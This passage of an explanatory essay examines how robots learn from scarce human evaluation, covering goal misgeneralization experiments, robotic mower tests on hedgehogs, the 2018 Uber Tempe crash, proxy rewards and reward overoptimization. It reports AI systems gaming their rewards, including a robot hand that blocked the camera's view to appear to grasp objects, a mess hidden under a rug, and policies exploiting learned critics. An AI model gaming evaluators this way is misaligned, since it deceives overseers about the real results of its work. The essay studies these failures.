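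If the rules differ on 0.2% of objects, the rule of three implies that the developer needs about 1,500 random checks for a 95% chance of including at least one such object. If all the checks take place in a factory where workers lock their phones away, even a large number of them won't include a phone. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing specific behaviours that ordinary test data may not reveal, such as what the robot does with a phone left on the floor.

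Experiments with the video game CoinRun support this distinction. A character runs from left to right past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end ran past a coin placed elsewhere. A different learning method, which also trained on unlabelled levels with the coin elsewhere, needed a single bit of information about which goal was right.

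But a few informative cases aren't always enough. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese near the upper right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a small area, the corner was no longer a perfect guide, but the agent kept relying on it until they made the area quite large. Shah and colleagues saw something similar in a game where agents earned rewards for apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only in short episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Their training had rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information they needed. Longer training episodes, which included periods without monsters, corrected the behaviour.

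Robots trained on very large datasets can have the same problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. Told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different parts of it, with different surroundings. The policies had learned to choose a task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

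Xing and colleagues give a formula for how closely the scene and the task are linked in such data, on a scale from 0 (the viewpoint gives no information about the task) to 1 (the viewpoint identifies the task exactly). For two sets of episodes that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints, the link is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* measures the variety within the sets as the sum of the entropies, in bits, of their tasks and viewpoints. If each set has one task and one viewpoint, *C* is 0 and the link is 1. If each has eight equally common tasks and eight equally common viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 3 bits, so *C* is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. It can fall further if the sets share tasks or viewpoints.

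Adding labelled phones may therefore do little for the cleaning robot if every phone was on a desk and every wrapper was on the floor. The robot could learn to clear the floor and leave the desk alone, which fits all those labels, and it would still put the fallen phone in the bin. The developer needs labelled examples of phones on the floor and wrappers on desks.

### Other causes of the same accident

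A robot can also throw away a phone because it mistook the phone for something else. If its vision system mistakes one phone in 20 for a wrapper, a robot that discards only unwanted things would still bin 5% of phones, while a robot with the small-and-loose rule would bin all of them. Correcting the second robot's rule alone would save 95 of every 100 phones, whereas improving its vision alone would save none. Vision errors would account for a larger share of the accidents if the camera were worse or the rule were better.

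*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the distinction is harder to draw. Someone asks a robot to move a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot recognises both objects and keeps its arm clear of the pitcher, but moving the lamp pulls the pitcher off the table. The robot may have misunderstood the scene by missing that the cord was caught, or it may have noticed this and then mispredicted the effects of the movement or misapplied its safety rule. More evaluations of how people feel about broken pitchers wouldn't help in either case.

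Such errors may be common. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out safety rules for a four-legged robot from its camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. One small test of a navigation system can't show what share of accidents perception errors cause in general, but it is evidence against blaming every accident on infrequent evaluation.

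Recent robots also start with more knowledge than the robot with 200 labels. Many use models trained on large amounts of text and images, which can associate phones with owners before anyone labels a phone in the office. Tsai and colleagues describe a safety system that used such knowledge to stop a robot arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. This knowledge probably makes the small-and-loose rule less likely for phones. It's much less useful for a folded receipt that one worker needs for an expense claim and another has thrown away. The coke-can result also suggests that a policy can learn a shortcut even after very broad training.

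A wrongly written objective leads to the same accident. If the reward counts only bare floor, the small-and-loose rule is the correct solution to the task the developer set. Rare checking and a wrong objective can also combine. If the robot gets full evaluations for 2% of objects and a reward for bare floor on the other 98%, the evaluations are too few to determine which rule it learns, and the bare-floor reward makes it more likely to learn the one that bins the phone.

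A change of environment can make past evaluations wrong, however many there were. Amodei and colleagues give the example of harsh cleaning materials that work well on a factory floor but could do a lot of harm in an office. Evaluators in the factory were right to approve them, and only evaluations made in the office, or a warning from someone who knows the difference, would correct the robot. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from scarce evaluation. Taylor and colleagues group the two because in both the system must recognise when its training data don't determine the answer. Grouping them makes sense for detecting the problem, but to fix it, a developer has to know whether to add to the old labels or replace them.

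D'Amour and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish some of these causes. Separately trained copies of the system should share the defect if the training data or the reward favour the wrong rule, but they may behave differently if several rules fit equally well. So a developer could train ten versions of the robot with different random seeds and show each the phone. If four bin it and six put it aside, the labels probably fit both rules. If all ten bin it, the cause is less clear, because copies can also agree when one rule is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently ran past the coin across seeds for this reason, even though both goals fitted their training equally well.

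## What do recorded accidents with robots show?

People who investigate a real accident usually have only one machine and the data it stored, with no retrained copies to compare. In two cases the evidence is good enough to ask what people wanted from the machine, what somebody checked instead and how often, and whether more checking would have prevented the harm. The first case involves robot lawnmowers and hedgehogs, and the second is the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018.

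### Robot lawnmowers and hedgehogs

Some owners let robot lawnmowers run unattended after dark, when hedgehogs are active. These owners presumably want short grass and unharmed animals. Most mowers can detect only that they have bumped into something or been lifted or blocked, and these signals are proxies for whether an animal is in the way. Mandatory safety measures stop the blades when the mower's body lifts, but by then the mower is already on top of the animal.

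In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues tested 18 models of robotic mower on the bodies of hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. Each mower drove at four hedgehogs of different weights, each in three positions, for a total of 216 tests. No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, not even the models with ultrasonic sensors or a camera. None detected the dependent young (under 200 g), though most of these were small enough to pass under the blades.

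In 36 tests, the mower passed over a young hedgehog and left no visible injury. The blades injured the body in 45 of the other 180 tests (25%). Seven models never cut a hedgehog, including the Honda HRM 40 Live, which was tested twelve times. Another Honda, the Miimo HRM 3000, cut one in eight of nine tests.

It is less clear which features make a mower safe. Mowers with fixed blades cut the hedgehog in 27 of 50 tests, compared with 18 of 130 for mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something harder than grass. But this comparison counts a dozen tests of one mower as independent, so a few bad models could make a feature look dangerous. In *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) tested 19 models, allowed for differences between them, and found no clear effect of any technical feature, although only two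 of the models had fixed blades. One mower turned away from a hedgehog without touching it, but drove over the body when they repeated the test. They suspect it had turned away because it detected something larger in the background, such as their camera.

A mower model that passes ten independent tests of this kind could still injure a hedgehog in 26% of encounters, by the same calculation as for clean rooms. Rasmussen and colleagues concluded from simulations that each model needs about 50 tests, and they proposed a standard safety test with 120 runs at dummies of two sizes. A mower would earn a "safe for hedgehogs" label only if it did no more than nudge or flip the dummy in every run. If the runs were independent, passing all 120 would put the upper bound on injuries at about 2.5% of encounters.

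Such testing is inexpensive. In the first study, Rasmussen and colleagues tested 17 of the 18 mowers in two days, in one garden. Yet they knew of no earlier systematic research on the danger to hedgehogs. Manufacturers may have run tests they did not publish, but cost does not seem to be why hedgehogs were left out of testing. The researchers also needed some help from the industry. In 2023, only two manufacturers supplied mowers, and 17 of the 19 models were tested in a hall at the headquarters of one of them, Husqvarna.

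The tests used dead hedgehogs, which can't run away or curl up, so the results show what a mower does on contact but not how often contact happens. Measuring that frequency requires observations on real lawns.

### Cut hedgehogs in Germany

Berger (2023), in *Occurrence and Characteristics of Cut Injuries in Hedgehogs in Germany*, collected 370 cases of hedgehogs with cut injuries from 71 care centres over 16 months. At least 47% of the animals died or had to be put down. About 60% had wounds more than 12 hours old when found.

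Nobody saw what made most of these cuts. Strimmers and ordinary mowers can injure hedgehogs too, so Berger compared how many freshly cut hedgehogs were found on each day of the week. German noise rules forbid most garden machines on Sundays but allow robot mowers, which are quieter. If the other machines caused most of the injuries, fewer freshly cut hedgehogs should be found on Sundays. The numbers did not differ significantly between days, and Berger takes this as a sign that robots could be responsible for many of the cuts.

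The inference is shaky. Only 121 animals had fresh wounds, or about 17 for each day of the week, so only a large difference between days would be detectable. A hedgehog injured by a strimmer on Saturday evening may be found on Sunday morning, when more people are in their gardens. The mower tests show that robots can cause such wounds, and the German cases show that the wounds occur, but neither shows what share of them robots caused.

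The true number of injured hedgehogs is certainly higher than 370. Berger explains that injured hedgehogs hide, that other animals eat the dead ones, and that many of the larger care centres did not take part. If people found and reported one case in ten, there were 3,700, and if one in fifty, 18,500. Recorded cases rose from 2022 to 2023, but Berger collected them through a Facebook group that opened in June 2022, so part of the rise may be because more people knew about the group.

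More frequent checks of the lawn after mowing would have helped some injured animals reach a vet sooner. They would not have changed what the mower did the next night, because it could not tell a hedgehog from any other obstacle. Checks before sale could have prevented more harm by keeping the worst models off the market. Rasmussen and colleagues also advise owners to check the lawn before they start the mower and to run it only in daylight, which avoids most encounters and requires no evaluation.

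### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The independent US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

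The car was supposed to complete its route without hitting anyone, so its software estimated where each nearby object would go. It first classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". For most classes, it predicted a path by combining the object's earlier positions with a likely goal, such as continuing along a lane. It assumed that an "other" object would stay where it was. If an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

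| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
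| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but the software discarded the evidence of this each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not allow for jaywalkers.

The car had enough time to stop, because its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. Within those limits, the car would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at its speed of about 20 metres per second.

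The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, either the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, but no alarm alerted her. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent a collision within its braking limits. In that situation, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when the operator turned the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

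#### A common event that the software did not cover

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents under the software's control, across all its test sites, and no test car hit a pedestrian in any of them. Even if all 50,000 runs had been independent and under the software's control, they would have shown only that a test car hit a pedestrian less than about once in 17,000 runs. They couldn't show that the software handled jaywalkers correctly, because a run can also end safely when the pedestrian waits or the operator brakes.

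Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. So the company had anticipated the danger and relied on the operator to deal with it. Its staff regularly reviewed recorded video while developing the software. If they had picked out the jaywalkers and compared their predicted paths with their real ones, they would probably have found the fault without anyone getting hurt. Another 50,000 runs would have added little, because the existing runs already contained the cases they needed.

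#### The operator and her supervisors

The operator in the car could have evaluated its driving constantly, but she spent 34% of the time that it was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

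The NTSB also blamed Uber for not guarding against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A camera in the car filmed the operator, but managers checked the videos infrequently, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed videos of this operator, who had completed the route 73 times. Nobody knows whether she had also used her phone on earlier trips, but if she had, a routine review could have revealed it.

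Of the checks in this case, evaluating the operator more often would have been the most likely to prevent the death. Uber later installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The company also put a second person back in each car.

A person who supervises a home robot through its cameras would have a similar job. After hours of uneventful tidying, the supervisor would find it hard to stay alert for the few seconds in which the robot picks up a phone, and harder if they were watching several homes. A company that counts those hours as supervised would need to measure whether the supervisor was watching the video.

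### Sensors, testing and cost

These accidents have simpler possible explanations than infrequent evaluation. For the mowers, the most convincing is poor sensors. A machine that can't detect a hedgehog before touching it will sometimes hurt one, even if many people have told its designers that hedgehogs matter. The Uber car's sensors, by contrast, detected the woman in good time and reported no faults, but the software then misinterpreted the data.

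Weak testing explains much of both cases, and it overlaps with the problem of evaluation. The mowers needed tests with hedgehogs, and the car needed tests with jaywalkers. The right answer was easy to determine in both cases, because a person can see at a glance that a mower has cut an animal or that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

Saving money may have contributed to the crash in Tempe. About five months earlier, Uber had cut its operators from two per car to one. The company said that this let it put more test vehicles on the road, and that a new tablet had made logging unusual events, which had been the second operator's job, easy enough for the driver to do. The NTSB put more weight on the company's safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

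Claims about what would have prevented the crash come partly from the companies involved. Uber ran a simulation in which its revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for the possibility that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the radars of the Uber and Volvo systems could interfere and their braking commands could conflict. Assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The NTSB also concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

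The mower caused harm because of limits in what it could sense, and the NTSB traced the car's wrong predictions to choices by its engineers, such as discarding an object's earlier positions. So neither case is a clean example of a robot that learned the wrong rule from too few labels. The accidents are good evidence that many uneventful runs can leave a common hazard untested. The experiments with mazes and video games remain more informative about how a trained policy extends a few human judgements to new objects, since the accidents offer little evidence on that.

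### Missing accidents and missing totals

Even good records often lack the total needed to turn a count into a rate. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It recorded only the checks that found a violation, so the 18 could have come from 20 checks, which would mean phone use was nearly universal, or from 2,000, which would suggest a much smaller problem. Similarly, nobody knows how many hedgehogs live in Germany, so Berger could not estimate how the injuries affect the population.

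Minor incidents are recorded in even less detail. In one of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, a test car hit a bent bollard that stuck out from a bicycle lane into the car's lane. A bollard is a familiar object, but the bend put this one in a new situation. The NTSB describes the collision in one sentence, without stating whether the sensors detected the bollard or whether earlier cars had passed it safely.

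Accidents in homes are even harder to trace. Investigators can demand a machine's data after a death on a public road, but no one investigates when a phone disappears from a living room. Even an owner who suspected the robot would rarely know how often anyone had checked what it threw away. The household scenarios that Tsai and colleagues analyse, such as a lamp cord caught on a pitcher, are hypothetical, though based as far as they can on documented incidents and laboratory experiments.

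## Can a cheaper signal stand in for the objective?

Developers can inspect only a small share of a robot's practice rooms, so they need easily measured signals to score the rest, even though such signals can fail, as the lawnmowers' bump sensors did.

### A ladder of signals

Amodei and colleagues describe three ways to judge whether a room is clean, each taking less effort than the last. A person can inspect the room for hours, the robot can ask someone "is the room clean?", or it can check for visible dirt. They suggest that a robot could learn from the inspections that the person's answer is a very useful approximation, and eventually that the dirt check is another that takes even less effort. It could then learn a good cleaning policy from extremely few inspections.

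| Signal | Human time per room | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed inspection | Hours | Nobody present knows a relevant fact, such as whose phone it is |
| Answer to "is the room clean?" | Seconds or minutes | The mess is out of sight, or something is missing that the person hasn't noticed |
| Check for visible dirt | None | As above, and when a stain looks like part of the carpet |

The robot has to learn how well each signal predicts the one that takes more effort to obtain, and under what conditions. Suppose the person's answer matches the inspection in 95% of rooms, and the dirt check matches the person's answer in 95%. The dirt check then matches the inspection in at least 90% of rooms, because at worst the two kinds of mismatch occur in different rooms.

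That average can hide a consistent error. The dirt check might be right in almost every room that had only rubbish on the floor, and wrong in every room where the robot threw away something valuable. The robot can learn this exception only if some of the inspected rooms contained valuables.

### Evidence of success, or its definition

Developers can use an easily observed signal, such as whether the user seems happy, in two ways. They can make it the reward, in which case anything that makes the user seem happy counts as success. Or they can keep the full evaluation as the reward, even though the robot receives it for only a few rooms, and use the user's reaction as evidence to help predict what an inspection would find. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, drew this distinction in an informal essay that the paper relies on heavily.

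A robot that hides a mess under the rug has succeeded if the user's reaction defines success. But if the robot treats the reaction only as evidence of the real reward, Amodei and colleagues expect it to avoid hiding the mess, because doing so would just break the link between the two.

Suppose inspectors examine 100 rooms whose users seemed happy. In ten of them the robot had swept the mess under the rug, and the inspectors reject all ten. They approve 88 of the other 90. A reward model based only on the user's reaction would predict 88% approval whether or not the robot hid the mess. A model that also used the robot's actions would predict about 98% approval when the robot cleaned properly and close to zero when it hid the mess, so hiding the mess would earn almost no reward. This works only if the inspectors look under the rug, because otherwise their approval is also just a proxy for a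 clean room.

In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an interview on the AXRP podcast, the AI researcher Scott Emmons compares such behaviour to a child sweeping debris under the couch so he can go and play. Emmons calls it *inflation*, which means making the state of the world appear better than it is.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes a robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using the judgements of people watching on a screen. They saw the hand from only one angle, and it learned to place its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. An occasional view from the side could have exposed the trick, if training gave that view priority over the usual one.

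Amodei and colleagues propose testing the same ability with video games. An agent would learn mainly from the score displayed on the screen, with only a few direct readings of the real score. In one version of the test, the agent could change the display without changing the real score. An agent that had learned when the display was reliable would gain nothing by tampering with it.

### Correcting a proxy with a few audits

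When a developer only wants to know how well the robot does on average, a few full evaluations, or audits, can correct a proxy even if nobody knows why the proxy is wrong. The developer averages the proxy over all the rooms, then adds the average of (true result − proxy) over the audited rooms.

Suppose the dirt check passes 96% of 10,000 rooms. People inspect 100 rooms chosen at random. The dirt check passed 96 of these, but the inspectors reject eight of the 96, as well as the four that the dirt check failed. The average difference between the inspectors' results and the dirt check's is −8/100, so the corrected estimate is 96% − 8% = 88%.

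The 100 inspections alone would also give an estimate of 88%, but with more uncertainty. Its standard error would be √(0.88 × 0.12/100), or about 3.2 percentage points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of √(0.08 × 0.92/100 + 0.96 × 0.04/10,000), or about 2.7 points. Without the dirt check, the developer would need about 143 inspections to get the same standard error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) develop this method for many kinds of estimate in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For averages, it closely follows the *difference estimator* from survey sampling. Using predictions from satellite images reduced the number of careful labels they needed to show that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared from 35 to 21. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 labels instead of 449. When they treated the predictions as correct, their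 estimated range missed the true value in every application they tried.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots. The researchers run a small number of real trials, simulate each of them, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulations. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%. They also give an example where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The correction improves the estimate only if the proxy's errors vary less than the true results do, so a proxy unrelated to the truth adds noise.

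Even a good correction applies only to the average. In the cleaning example, it implies that about 800 of the 9,600 passed rooms are unsatisfactory, but it doesn't identify them. If one room in 5,000 has a phone on the floor, there is only a 2% chance that any of the 100 audited rooms had one, so the 88% figure contains almost no information about phones.

The correction also stops being valid once the robot trains against the proxy. The basic method assumes that the audited rooms and the others come from the same source, but training changes how the robot cleans. Suppose training raises the dirt check's pass rate from 96% to 99%. The old correction would then put the true rate at 91%. But if the robot achieved this partly by pushing dirt under furniture, inspectors might now reject 25 of every 99 rooms that pass, and the true rate would be 74%. The developer would need new audits to measure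 it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to certain kinds of change in the data. Training against the proxy causes an especially difficult kind of change, because it makes the proxy's mistakes more common. If the dirt check overrates some way of cleaning, the robot gets too much reward for it and learns to use it more often.

### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cleaning robot. Its designer notices that the robot's success is ordinarily proportional to how much bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then uses more than it needs, or pours bleach down the drain. This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

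Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this must happen. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but the robot's proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, past a certain point the robot can improve one attribute only by letting another get worse.

In their example, the true objective is the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose the attributes are bare floors, speed, care for belongings and care for furniture, that none can fall below zero, and that the proxy is the sum of the first two. The table shows what happens as the robot shifts its effort towards the proxy.

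| Bare floors and speed (each) | Belongings and furniture (each) | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide until the true objective reaches 20, because at first the floors are dirty and the robot is slow. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective falls, eventually below its starting value.

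Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could reduce one of those attributes slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy's value, so the robot would not yet have settled.

This alone is not necessarily harmful. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true objective below any chosen level *u*. The first is that the states that are possible and worth at least *u* form a *compact* set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

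The proof starts with the possible states worth at least *u*. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still trade a little of an attribute the proxy omits for more of one it includes. The resulting state scores higher on the proxy than every state worth at least *u*, so it must be worth less than *u*. A robot that keeps raising the proxy towards its maximum will therefore end up in a state worth less than *u*.

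Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute adds less and less value per unit of resources, with the extra value eventually approaching zero. The condition on how far attributes can fall matters too. In the table, if care for belongings and furniture could never fall below 4, the true objective would end at about 19.7, still better than the 16 it started with. The theorem describes the result of complete optimisation, so it doesn't show how soon a real robot would start to do harm.

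#### Updating the proxy at intervals

A person can do better by changing the proxy as the situation changes, including the attributes whose improvement would currently add the most value for the resources used. At the start of the example, an extra unit of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on floors or speed as on belongings or furniture. When all four attributes reach 5, this advantage disappears, and the person should stop the robot.

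Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly updating the proxy guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between updates. The guarantee lasts until the most valuable attribute outside the proxy is as valuable as those inside it. If the robot can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, because it could do great damage for a tiny gain in the proxy. If it can hold everything outside the proxy constant, repeated updates can lead to the best possible result, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this would be difficult to implement.

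The model also assumes that the person can see the full state of the world at every update. For a cleaning robot, the person would have to know about the phone in the bin, which takes a full evaluation. Updating therefore requires one inspection per interval instead of an inspection of every room. This reduces the number of inspections, but a faster robot needs them more often.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a more extreme case, in which a highly capable system optimises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, as with an untrained humanoid robot, which would probably fall over. Limiting the system's capabilities by the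 right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. An office-cleaning robot is far less capable than the system in the paper, but both theories imply that a proxy good enough for a weak optimiser can be dangerous for a strong one.

### What experiments have measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the standard experiment on overoptimisation. Measuring it with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language-model answers against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores rose at first and then declined.

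For reinforcement learning, the formula *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) fitted the true reward. Here *d* is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and its dataset. The true reward peaks at log *d* = α/β − 1, and the gain disappears at log *d* = α/β, where *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so the problem occurs even without a separate reward model.

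More labels delay the decline, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain in a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* is the share of answers relevant to a given request. If *p* is 1 and *K* is large, increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. The formula also suggests that developers should let a policy move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of *M*.

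Their experiments covered the same range of *M*, again with a large model in place of human judges. The best achievable true reward closely followed the square root of log *M*, although log *M* fitted nearly as well in several settings. A straight line fitted much worse. They selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training new policies, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

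Sometimes the true reward never rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the training didn't achieve what its developers wanted. This isn't strictly overoptimisation, because the true reward didn't fall.

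#### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the experiment closest to the cleaning robot case, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026, *CriticHack*) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of a robot's attempt. The arm sometimes opened the upper drawer instead, which they call a *wrong-object failure*. For comparison, they also trained the arm using the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened.

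| | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Simulation, trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Simulation, trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Real arm, before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Real arm, trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Real arm, trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Success rose under both rewards, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with Robometer and would have missed that the robot opened the wrong drawer far more often.

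Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained policy, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the ideal policy when training penalises moving far from the starting policy. The formula multiplies each outcome's original probability by e^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the outcome's reward and τ sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to total 100%. An outcome that scores lower than success still becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Most early attempts barely moved a drawer, so opening any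 drawer scored well by comparison.

They tested this explanation on another task, in which the arm had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong stacks. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase in the other two. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the explanation than fitting it to the results afterwards. Developers can run the same check before training, but they would still need to label wrong-object failures separately, which requires anticipating them.

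### What this means for the phone

As before, the dirt check gives a phone in the bin the same score as one on a desk, because it doesn't take ownership into account. Suppose it counts anything on the floor as dirt, and that before training, a robot leaves 70% of phones on the floor, bins 20% and puts 10% on a desk. Suppose also that the penalty for moving away from this starting policy is set so that a reward of 1 multiplies an outcome's probability by ten before rescaling. The table compares training on the dirt check with training on a signal that gives no reward for a binned phone.

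| Where the phone ends up | Before training | Trained on the dirt check | Trained on a signal that registers ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a desk | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| In the bin | 20% | 54% | 11% |
| Still on the floor | 70% | 19% | 37% |

The dirt check nearly triples both the number of phones the robot saves and the number it throws away. Training on this check can't change the ratio of two phones thrown away for every one saved, because both outcomes get the same reward.

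More proxies help only if at least one of them depends on who owns the objects. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for example by taking their average or minimum, but warn that some bad behaviour may affect all of them in the same way. Visible dirt, cleaning time and the user's first impression of the room could all be perfect even if the robot has thrown a phone in the bin.

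Luo and colleagues found a fix for the drawer task that needs no labels. They redrew the images of each attempt so that every object the instruction didn't name was back where it started, then scored the redrawn images. The arm no longer got credit for opening the wrong drawer. After training on these scores, success in simulation rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9, about the same as with the true completion signal.

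The same repair could protect a phone if the instruction were "pick up the candy wrappers", since the redrawn image would show the phone back on the floor. It's less useful for "throw away the litter", because the program that redraws the image would first have to classify the phone as litter or not.

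## How much can a robot learn from a few human judgements?

A person usually has to say who owns an object, and a developer can collect only a few such judgements. How useful these are depends on what the robot can learn from the episodes that nobody judged.

### Learning from episodes without a reward

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the system is evaluated on every episode but sees its reward on only some of them. The aim is for it to learn almost as quickly as if it saw the reward on all of them. As a baseline, Amodei and colleagues suggest training only on the episodes with a visible reward, which they expect to be very slow.

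Paul Christiano's essay on the subject proposes comparing learners by *N* + 1000*F*, where *N* is the total number of episodes a learner uses and *F* is the number that come with feedback. Lower scores are better. Suppose one learner needs 2,000 episodes to clean well, all with feedback, and another needs 100,000, of which 200 have feedback. The first scores 2,000 + 2,000,000 = 2,002,000, nearly seven times the second's score of 100,000 + 200,000 = 300,000.

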